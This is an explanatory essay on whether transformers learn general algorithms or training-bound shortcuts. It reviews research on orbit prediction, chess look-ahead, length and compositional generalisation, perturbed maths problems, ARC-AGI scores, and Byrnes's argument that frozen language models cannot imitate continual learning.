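In 2022 Bingbin Liu and colleagues studied shortcuts in transformers trained to simulate finite-state machines, which recognise regular languages. Limited depth forces the networks to work in parallel, for example by counting all the 1s in a string at once to decide whether the total is odd.

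Such a shortcut can be a correct algorithm. The trained networks were nearly always right on strings like those in training, but became unreliable on strings that were longer or had a different proportion of 1s. This is probably because training covers the possible totals very unevenly. In random strings of 40 bits, the total is usually close to 20, and fewer than one string in a million contains 35 or more 1s. A network can therefore learn which totals near 20 are odd without learning a rule that works for every total.

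The researchers had changed the statistics of the input but not the rule, so a network that had learned the rule would have been unaffected. Letting the model write out intermediate states made it more reliable. The limit on depth can therefore contribute to failures in unfamiliar cases, because it pushes a network towards shortcuts that training only partly covers.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

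In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a transformer that learns to predict data accurately also learns the laws behind it. They trained a model with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, with each planet's position given as tokens. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect).

They then fine-tuned the model to output the gravitational force on a planet, which follows from Newton's law:

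$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. A model that used this law to predict orbits should need few examples to predict the force. The transformer was given 1% of the true forces in our solar system and predicted the rest poorly.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. Five separate samples produced five different formulas. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance at all. For comparison, they trained a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same method recovered Newton's law every time.

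Vafa and colleagues found a similar problem with the board game Othello. Models that nearly always predicted legal moves tended to treat different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves. Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, also learned a partial solution. When the researchers fine-tuned it to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the legal moves right.

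The transformer did worse than the other models on a simpler task, in which a marker moves left or right along a line of five positions. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned each model on small datasets that gave every position a random label. They then checked whether the model gave the same answer for different sequences of moves that ended at the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48, an LSTM 0.78 and the other recurrent-style models between 0.57 and 0.62. This is some evidence that the transformer's inductive bias is poorly suited to tracking a changing state.

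Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that part of the failure with orbits came from how the data was presented. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given every interval its own token. At the start of training, the model's representations of neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those of distant ones, and even the fully trained model had only a rough map of space. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the training inputs, so that the model learned to recover from its small errors.

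These changes improved the predictions but didn't produce Newton's law. That depended on how many past positions the model could use. The researchers measured how accurately a linear formula could read two kinds of quantity from the model's activations:

| Past positions available | Gravitational force ($R^2$) | Shape of the ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

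Given 100 past positions, the model fitted ellipses to orbits, as Kepler did, rather than using the force that explains them, as Newton did. Given only two, it had little history to fit a curve to, and its activations encoded the force almost exactly. The model with the longer history also made better long-range predictions, so ordinary training did not favour Newton's approach.

Liu and colleagues used the same central mass for every orbit, so the force depended only on position and was easier to represent than in the original experiment. Their measurements also don't prove that the network used the force to make its predictions. Still, an ellipse is a true and general description of a planet's path around a star. It wouldn't describe the path of a spacecraft that fires its engines halfway through an orbit, but the training data didn't require the model to predict such paths.

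### The argument over MuZero

Byrnes gave tree search as his example of an algorithm that networks can't run efficiently. Gwern's counterexamples included TreeQN, AlphaZero and MuZero, the predecessor of EfficientZero. DeepMind described MuZero in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). Another reader replied that DeepMind had programmed the tree search into MuZero, so it wasn't an example of a network doing without one.

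Gwern said that MuZero's search wasn't Monte Carlo tree search, because it doesn't play random games through to the end, but added that the name didn't matter. In Gwern's view, nearly all of MuZero's skill came from the network, and the search mostly corrected an occasional blind spot. The other reader answered that DeepMind had never tested MuZero at chess or Go without search, and that the bare network of an earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, was not very strong.

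Both sides could find support in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick and colleagues, 2020), which removed parts of MuZero's planning to see what each contributed. With search, the MuZero trained for this study won 72% of its games on a small Go board against a program of strong amateur level. One reader took the results to mean that it would lose to that program without search. But the study also found that planning helped most during training, and that looking only two steps ahead worked surprisingly well even in Go. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that planning alone was not enough for strong generalisation, which counts against the idea that built-in search would solve the problem of unfamiliar cases.

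### Chess in a single pass

Four years later, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss and colleagues, 2024) was a much stronger test of whether a transformer can match the results of search. The researchers took positions from 10 million chess games and had Stockfish, a leading chess engine that uses search, estimate the value of each legal move. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million weights to predict these values. The model simply plays the move with the highest predicted value, and it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people in fast online games.

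Chess has far too many positions for memorised answers to explain this result. The result also makes Byrnes's guess of a millionfold penalty look much too pessimistic, at least for playing well rather than reproducing every step of the search. But Stockfish had already done the searching for billions of training examples, and the transformer still didn't match it perfectly. An engine can also keep searching when a position is difficult, which a single pass through a transformer can't do.

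A chess network could play well by looking ahead or just by recognising promising patterns. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, using the network from Leela Chess Zero with its external search switched off. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. The researchers kept 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, choosing those that the network solved and a weaker version didn't, because these were the least likely to be solvable by simple pattern recognition.

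In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. The researchers ran the network on a slightly altered board where a different move was best, then copied the activations for a single square into the run on the original board. In layer 10, replacing the activations for the square of the third move (h4 in this puzzle) was equivalent, on average, to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, the next most influential square would have cut it only to about 37%.

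They also found an attention head that often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, blocking this one connection had an effect at least as large as cutting the probability from 50% to 18%. A simple readout of the activations identified the best third move 92% of the time.

These results are good evidence of look-ahead in the selected puzzles, though Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network uses it in every position. Many of the puzzles involved sacrificing a piece, and the effects were weaker in those that didn't. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network could process information up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play, but this varied greatly with the position.

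Look-ahead doesn't always determine the final move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studied "forgotten" puzzles, where the correct move appears in the network's middle layers but not in its final answer. It repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles to see whether the look-ahead had failed, and concluded that the network's learned preferences had overridden it. A network can therefore contain a fairly general procedure and still give the wrong answer because preferences learned in training outweigh the procedure's result.

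The chess results don't show what transformers would learn if no existing search program could supply the training examples. Leela's network learned from games in which an external search chose the moves, and Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish. Developers have few comparable sources of training examples outside games and fields where answers can be checked automatically.

### When training finds the general algorithm

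Trained transformers differ in how closely they imitate an algorithm. A trained attention layer can carry out a known algorithm exactly, Leela's network does a limited search in some positions, and a language model may add numbers with hundreds of overlapping rules. Byrnes was too pessimistic if he meant that a transformer can only approximate another kind of processing within its training range. But he was right that a network can perform well in training without learning the procedure that produced the data.

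Training reduces prediction error, so it should produce a general algorithm only when that is the easiest way for that network to predict its data. In the regression experiment, every prompt had a new rule, so memorised answers were useless, and the algorithm fitted into one layer. In Othello, a model could predict the next move without knowing the whole board. In the orbit experiments, the format of the coordinates and the length of the history changed what the network learned, even though the physics was the same.

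More data therefore helps most if it includes cases where the shortcuts fail. Vafa and colleagues' 20 billion tokens contained only orbits, and an ellipse predicts all of them. Training on collisions, rockets and falling objects as well would make separate shortcuts less efficient and a shared law more useful, although nobody has shown that this would be enough. A larger network could make learning a general algorithm more or less likely, because it has more layers to run one but also more room to store special rules.

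Nobody can write down the correct algorithm for drafting a contract or choosing a research project, so researchers can't look for its steps inside a large language model. For most of what these models do, the evidence comes from how their performance changes on unfamiliar problems.

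## How performance changes on unfamiliar problems

Byrnes claimed that a transformer's imitation of reasoning breaks down on unfamiliar problems. But problems can be unfamiliar in several ways, and a model that handles one kind may fail on another.

| Kind of novelty | Example | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Longer problems | Multiplying five-digit numbers after training on three-digit ones | A procedure that works at any size, and enough accuracy to finish it |
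| New combinations of known parts | Following "jump twice" after learning "jump" and "walk twice" | Parts that it can use separately |
| Changed surface details | A familiar sum with new names, new numbers or an irrelevant remark | The ability to ignore what doesn't affect the answer |
| New rules | Working out an unknown game by playing it | The ability to infer a rule from the evidence at hand |

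### What counts as outside the training data?

Researchers who train a small model themselves know exactly what is in its training data, but outsiders can't know this about a commercial model trained on much of the internet. That model's training data certainly includes many worked multiplications, school problems and puzzle solutions. Even a problem that appears nowhere online may break down into parts that do. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, point out that most problems can be split up in many ways, some much easier than others, so it is hard to say how much new reasoning an answer required.

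A formula for the distance between training and test data doesn't solve this. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average error on $n$ training examples, $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected error on the test problems, and $B$ is the largest possible error. $\Delta$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions assign to the same event. If no test problem could have appeared in training, $\Delta$ is 1. The upper bound on the test error is then more than $2B$, twice the largest possible error, so it is useless. The bound is the same whether the test problems are sums with one new digit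 or questions in an unknown language.

The evidence therefore comes from small models with narrow training, for which the test problems are certainly new, and from broadly trained large models that may have seen similar problems before.

### Longer problems

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and a problem of choosing numbers from a list. ChatGPT multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers correctly only 55% of the time, and GPT-4 only 59%. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, the largest of which were three digits by three and four digits by two. The fine-tuned model solved almost all new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones.

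The same thing happened when they trained GPT-3 on solutions with every step written out. They also continued training long after accuracy had levelled off, in case the model learned a general method late. The two longest runs cost $50,000 and $40,000 and did not improve performance on larger problems.

Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations from their training data. The last digit of a product, for example, depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get that digit right without doing the rest of the multiplication. These shortcuts resemble the overlapping arithmetic rules that Nikankin and colleagues found inside language models.

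Baherwani and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 multiplies four-digit numbers almost perfectly, so the failure at four and five digits was not a permanent limit of transformers. But the result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 generalised from short numbers, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it was trained on longer ones.

### The Illusion of Thinking dispute

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) that models trained to reason at length also failed once problems passed a certain size. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $N$ disks takes $2^N - 1$ moves, which is 31 moves for five disks and 255 for eight.

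The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, among others. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks and almost always failed with eight. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began to write less reasoning. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help, even though the models then only had to carry it out.

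Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiment was at fault. The most serious mistake was including unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and counting the models' answers to them as failures. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river without leaving an actor with someone else's agent. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a puzzle with $N$ pairs and a boat for $k$ people has a solution only if $k \ge 4$ or $N \le 2k - 1$. A boat for three can therefore take at most five pairs across, but the Apple researchers used six or more.

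Lawsen also argued that the models ran into limits on answer length. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows solutions for up to 12 disks. Lawsen acknowledged that the models failed well below 12 disks, but some had written that they were stopping to avoid an overlong answer. When Lawsen asked for a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, several models did so with very high accuracy, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

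In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible river crossings and the towers with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, which a limit on output length can't explain. They also gave a fair answer to Lawsen's experiment, arguing that a program for the Tower of Hanoi is poor evidence of reasoning because the models had probably seen it in training.

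Small random slips don't fully explain the failures either. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so if every move carries the same risk of error, an extra disk roughly squares the chance of success. A model that solved 97% of five-disk puzzles would still solve about 78% of eight-disk ones. Claude's accuracy fell much faster. It was also inconsistent, sometimes making more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but going wrong before move 50 with 12.

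Familiarity may be part of the explanation. Claude could make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed a river crossing that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that larger river crossings are rare on the web. If so, how often a puzzle appeared in the training data mattered more than how many moves it required.

### Current models on long calculations

Koplow and colleagues tested two models of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on a task designed to leave no shortcut. A hidden formula consists of many small terms, and each term is a product of bits. The model receives the first $g$ terms and 32 examples of the formula's output, and has to find the next term. In each example the output is

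$$y = \left(a_1 M_1 \oplus a_2 M_2 \oplus \cdots \oplus a_g M_g\right) \oplus M_{g+1}$$

Each $M_j$ is 1 only if three particular bits are all 1, and each switch $a_j$ is randomly on or off. The result of $\oplus$ is 1 if an odd number of the parts are 1. The model must calculate the part in brackets, cancel it, and work out which of the 220 possible sets of three bits, chosen from 12, makes up $M_{g+1}$.

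| Known terms | Sol without tools | Opus without tools | Sol with code | Opus with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Four more of Sol's attempts with code ended in server errors.

The models had clearly worked out what to do, since they could solve the shorter problems and write programs for the longer ones. But they couldn't carry out a long calculation without mistakes. With 127 known terms, about half are switched on in any example, so a model that uses all 32 examples has to evaluate about 2,000 terms. Even at 99.9% accuracy per term, it would get them all right only 13% of the time.

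Running the code was essential. In a separate test, two smaller Qwen models solved one step with a program, then tried the next step without being able to run the program. They still had its code and could revise their answers three times, but their accuracy was no better than chance.

Byrnes's claim about unfamiliar cases therefore holds for these models on this task when they work alone on problems much larger than those they can solve. It doesn't hold for a system that can run programs. But using a program works only if the model can specify the procedure precisely, which is harder for writing a legal argument than for cancelling bits.

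### What would general length mean?

Adding a few digits or disks can't show that a model has learned a procedure that works at any length. Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, propose an exact standard. The model first trains on a fixed number of examples with sizes up to $T_0$. For every larger size $T$, it may then train on only

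$$C_0 \log\frac{T}{T_0}$$

additional examples, where $C_0$ is a constant. It has captured the algorithm if it then solves problems of size $T$ with probability greater than $1-\delta$. This must be possible for every sufficiently small $\delta$, though $T_0$, $C_0$ and the initial amount of training may depend on it.

Under this rule, going from problems of size 10 to size 100 may take only as many extra examples as going from 100 to 1,000. A model that had to relearn the task at each size would need far more. Davidovich and Ringel allow some extra training because attention tends to spread more thinly over longer inputs, so even a correct procedure may need a small adjustment.

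In their experiments, transformers appeared to capture sorting and a simple form of pattern completion. They also captured matching a short string on average, though some training runs did worse. They did not capture finding the shortest path through a network, calculating the maximum flow through one, or parsing a formal grammar. The experiments covered at most a roughly 300-fold increase in size, and no experiment can check every size. The models were also not allowed to write out their reasoning.

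Davidovich and Ringel prove that, under their assumptions about training, even infinitely wide transformers cannot capture tasks whose computation grows faster than about $T^3$. Finding shortest paths is within that limit, so the theorem doesn't explain the failure. Earlier theory shows that a transformer with enough layers can solve a closely related path problem, which suggests that training didn't find the right weights.

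### New combinations of known parts

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on two simple operations on strings of letters. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. The models were trained to apply two operations in a row and write out the intermediate result.

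The models solved every problem of the kinds they had seen. In one test, they had practised three of the four possible ordered pairs of two operations and were then tested on the fourth, which applied the second operation twice. They produced a fully correct solution only 0.01% of the time. Their written reasoning was correct in every case, but the final answer was almost always wrong.

Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to reach four. Zhao and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

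An obvious objection is that these models' training covered very little. When the data contain only two operations and three permitted pairs, little in them would teach a model that operations combine freely. Some of the other tests used an operation that had never appeared in training, and unless the question explained it, no learner could have known what to do. The researchers found similar patterns in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and in existing models with 8 and 14 billion that they fine-tuned. Size alone therefore didn't solve the problem, but all these models had learned the task from the same narrow kind of data.

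The models quickly learned to solve problems of the missing kind when these made up only about 0.015% of the data for further training. This suggests that the architecture can represent the combination. The models seem to have learned the wrong rule earlier because nothing in their training data contradicted it.

Lake and Baroni tested what happens when training does contradict such rules. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they trained a small transformer on many tiny artificial languages. In each language, a made-up word might stand for a coloured circle or for an operation such as repeating the previous circle three times. The network was given a few examples and then had to follow new instructions that combined the same words. The meanings changed from one language to the next, so memorising them did not help.

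Lake and Baroni gave people and the network the same kind of task in a language that was new to both. People answered about 81% of the questions correctly, and the network about 82%, with some of the same mistakes. A standard transformer can therefore match people at combining known parts, at least on small problems, if its training requires it to combine them. Von Oswald and colleagues' regression experiment was similar, with a new rule in every prompt.

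The network still failed when the correct output was longer than those in its training data. Learning to combine parts had not enabled it to produce longer outputs, so success on one kind of unfamiliar problem is weak evidence that a model will succeed on another.

### Changed details

The school arithmetic problems in GSM8K are old and popular enough for many models to have seen the answers. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of them into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Of the 25 models tested, 21 did better on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. The researchers concluded that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

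They also reported that scores varied between sets of 100 problems, with the best and worst sets differing by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and by about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Chance can produce gaps of this size. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each problem, its scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of four points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically differ by about 18. That gap would be somewhat smaller if the problems varied in difficulty.

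Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reanalysed the comparison with statistics that allow for repeated versions of the same problem. Only 8 of the 20 open models they retested showed a significant change. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, and after they adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant in about half of those eight models. The larger numbers may help explain why so many models did worse, since every model was tested on the same ones.

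Their result doesn't prove that the other 12 models were unaffected, because with only 100 original problems, a real drop of a few points can easily fail to reach statistical significance. They also left out OpenAI's models and the most striking part of the original study, which added irrelevant remarks to the problems.

In one of those problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Remarks like this cut the accuracy of the worst-affected model, Phi-3-mini, by over 65%. Some models improved little even when shown eight worked versions of the same problem without the remark.

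School problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so the models may have learned from them to subtract such a number when one appears. A pupil who expects every number in an exam question to matter might make the same mistake. But the models kept making it even when the examples showed the correct steps, which suggests the tendency was strong.

Newer models handle these changes better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes a test that gradually increased each kind of change to the same 100 problems. Irrelevant material caused performance to collapse only in GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Changes in format and wording had little effect on the stronger models. However, developers have had access to the original problems and the published criticism since 2024, so some of the improvement may come from training on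 such distractions.

### New rules and ARC-AGI

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system works out rules it hasn't seen before. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every enclosed shape, and the system has to apply the rule to another grid. Most of the rules are easy for people because they involve familiar ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

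On version 2 of the ARC-AGI benchmark, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. The winner of the 2025 ARC Prize competition, which limits computing resources, scored 24.03%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

The strongest competition entries repeatedly proposed, checked and revised solutions. ARC tasks suit this method because checking a rule against the example grids can show that it is wrong. A high score is therefore mostly evidence of what a model can do when it can write and reread its work, or of what a larger system can do, rather than of what a single forward pass can do.

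A system could also succeed by trying a huge number of possible rules, so ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, reports the cost per task as well as the score. High scores no longer have to be expensive, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on version 1 at 52 cents per task, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that all these tasks have the same structure. Each has one correct answer, and the system finds it by looking for the simplest rule that fits the examples. Many real problems have several acceptable answers and no clean examples. A system could become very good at this format without being equally good at discovering rules elsewhere.

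Version 3 changed the format to turn-based games, which the system plays without being given instructions or told how to win (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). It has to explore, work out what its actions do and identify the goal. People can solve all the games.

The score also depends on how many actions the system takes compared with people. If a person finishes a level in 40 actions and a model needs 400, the model is a tenth as efficient. A very low score can therefore mean that a model rarely wins, or that it wins only after much trial and error. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) presents this as the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn. However, the score measures only learning within the game, whereas Chollet's definition of intelligence also counts earlier practice.

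| Date (2026) | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

ARC Prize published both of Astra's results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For direct comparisons, ARC Prize uses the Standard harness (the software that connects the model to the game), which works the same way for every company's models. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the record of earlier events that it can still consult. OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the test, while ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

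The model was the same, so the 37-point gap came from the surrounding software. One plausible explanation is that Astra could usually work out the rules, but lost track of some of what it had learned during long games under the Standard harness. If so, 62.7% understates its ability to infer new rules, and 99.9% is the score of the model combined with a well-designed memory. Astra is also reported to use recurrence, so it is unclear what either score implies for plain transformers.

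ARC Prize runs these tests on unpublished games, so Astra is unlikely to have been trained on the same ones. But OpenAI could have trained it on thousands of similar games. Developers have a good reason to train for a famous benchmark, and Sutskever suspected that they do. Outsiders can't tell how much of the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% came from training on similar games and how much came from a better general ability to explore.

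### Is there a fixed boundary?

Better training has moved the boundary of what transformers can solve, so the architecture does not fix that boundary. GPT-5.5 can do multiplications that GPT-4 could not, and strong models no longer fail badly when a school problem contains an irrelevant remark. In the letter experiments, a tiny amount of new data was enough to repair a failure. The evidence suggests that training coverage is the main reason for these changes.

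Long exact calculations are a partial exception. Models can state the right procedure and still fail to carry it out. The length of calculation they can manage has also increased, but they still fail on longer ones. So far, giving models tools has addressed this more reliably than training has, though only where a program can do the calculation.

Broad coverage in the training data can help in two ways. A model may have practised problems much like the new one, or it may have seen so many different problems that a general method was the easiest thing to learn, as in Lake and Baroni's experiment. Both would raise scores on an existing benchmark, but they should lead to different results on a new benchmark that developers haven't had time to train for.

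Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98% on version 1 of ARC-AGI, but it scored 0.37% on version 3 in the figures ARC Prize published when that version was released. Version 3 scores efficiency, which exaggerates the drop, and playing a game takes skills that completing a grid doesn't. Even so, near-perfect performance at finding rules in grids carried over very poorly to finding them in games. Half a year later, a newer model did well on version 3. Many unfamiliar problems at work resemble a newly released test, because they come up once, in one company, and no developer trains the next model on them.

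## Whether a trained model can keep learning

A person who meets an unfamiliar problem at work usually handles the next one like it better, but a deployed language model generally doesn't, because its developer has frozen its weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, points out that praising a model during a chat doesn't change its weights. Freezing the weights also protects the model for now, since hostile users could otherwise teach it to be racist.

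In March 2026 Byrnes returned to this problem and argued that a transformer can't acquire the ability to keep learning by imitating something that has it. He used "real" continual learning to mean what happens to a game-playing network over a million games, or to a person over 20 years in a new career. Such a learner picks up new ways of understanding the world as well as new facts, builds later learning on earlier learning, and can discover things nobody has shown it.

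### Copying a learner

Byrnes's main example is a network like DQN, DeepMind's Atari player. It estimates the total future reward $Q_w(s,a)$ from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, where $w$ stands for its weights. Leaving out some refinements, each update is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\left[r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q_{w_t}(s_{t+1},a) - Q_{w_t}(s_t,a_t)\right]\nabla_w Q_{w_t}(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. The term in brackets measures how much better the move turned out than the network predicted. If the network predicted 2, the reward is 1 and the network now predicts 3 more, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ the difference is $1 + 2.7 - 2 = 1.7$, so the update raises the estimate for that move.

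Suppose a transformer learns to predict every move this network makes in Breakout, from its random start through a million updates. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play. It may match the skill the network had reached. But the network would keep improving over the next 10 million moves and might find strategies it had never used before. Byrnes expects that the transformer would do neither, even with all 10 million moves in its context window.

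The teacher's next move depends on $w_t$, which is the result of a long chain of updates, each starting from the one before. The frozen transformer has to produce the same move using only its activations. The difficulty is the number of dependent steps. Another commenter said that a transformer with $D$ layers can carry out at most on the order of $D$ steps of gradient descent in a pass, however long its context. Storage is probably not the difficulty, since GPT-3's cache holds about 4.8 billion numbers when its window is full, while a standard DQN has fewer than 2 million weights.

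An ideal imitator would not have this problem. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every possible program, would eventually identify the teacher's own learning algorithm and run it, but no real computer can do this. Training a transformer only selects among the functions its layers can compute, so it finds whichever one comes closest to the teacher. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run those steps and change the weights, which is no longer just imitation.

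He thinks the same applies to language models that imitate people. A model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of introductory category theory, because its training text includes people at both stages. But it can't imitate Joe's learning process well enough to spend years building a new field.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and suggested that longer context windows might provide the learning it needs. Byrnes imagines sealing such a datacentre for the equivalent of 100 years. He thinks human geniuses would come out with new sciences and schools of philosophy, but frozen language models would not. He accepts that future models might reproduce what the people would do in one minute, since people can't learn much in a minute either.

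### What he does not claim

Byrnes asked readers not to conclude from this argument that language models are dumb or that they can't scale to superintelligence. He also left open whether someone could build a continual learning system that contains a language model. He thought any such system would get its ability to learn from the code that collects data and updates the weights, not from having imitated people.

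When a commenter asked whether the argument covered models trained by reinforcement learning, Byrnes admitted he had been "a bit sloppy" and separated several beliefs. Besides the claim about imitation, he thinks no kind of training, including reinforcement learning, can teach a frozen network to imitate millions of learning steps. He also thinks a model can use a set of concepts fluently only if nearly all of them are in its weights. And he doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights, though he called this last one off-topic.

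The wider claims matter more for general intelligence than the narrow one. Developers need a model that can learn while it is being used, whether or not it can imitate DQN, and it might do so with methods very different from a million small weight updates.

### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes illustrates his claim about concepts with a thought experiment. A developer removes linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data. A user then puts several linear algebra textbooks into the context window and asks difficult questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts the model will fail.

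Linear algebra is hard to learn because its concepts depend on each other. A sentence about row operations and elementary matrices means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what a matrix is, and the sentence that explains matrices may use other unfamiliar words. As a student works through a textbook, her brain changes, so a page she couldn't follow in the first week makes sense in the fourth. A trained model given the same textbook in its context keeps the same weights, so on every forward pass it has to process the textbook again before it can choose a token.

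On this account, notes don't help because the model has to understand them too. If the student could send her finished notebook back to herself on the first day, she would still need weeks to learn what was in it. Byrnes thinks the model would fail just as badly with the working notes of Arthur Cayley, one of the mathematicians who developed matrices in the 1800s.

Simple exercises wouldn't settle the matter. The definition of an eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only stretches or shrinks. A model that knows ordinary arithmetic could follow the definitions and write out

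$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\3\end{pmatrix}=3\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

and so confirm that $(1,1)$ is an eigenvector. It is much harder to realise that eigenvectors would help with a problem about vibrating bridges that doesn't mention them. Byrnes's test requires this second kind of understanding.

Nobody has run the experiment. Byrnes offers indirect evidence. He notes that companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and he reports that models struggle with large private codebases full of unfamiliar connections. Both observations fit his view, but they also fit the simpler explanation that models do better on what they were trained on.

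One commenter objected that ten years ago the same reasoning would have ruled out models doing eight-hour programming tasks, which involve learning how unfamiliar code works. Byrnes replied that someone who had read 2 billion lines of code could do those tasks without learning anything new, by recombining what they knew. That may be true, but it means no success by an ordinary model can count against his argument. Only a model whose training data leaves out the relevant concepts would be a clean test.

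### Can notes or the cache carry the new idea?

A commenter named Alex, who gave the most detailed reply, agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test but thought continued scaling might change this. He suggested that a model could use many passes to work out what a matrix is and then write a clear explanation. When later passes read the explanation, the keys and values cached at its final full stop could hold a rich representation of the idea. Alex argued that, for the next pass, a changed cache differs little in principle from changed weights.

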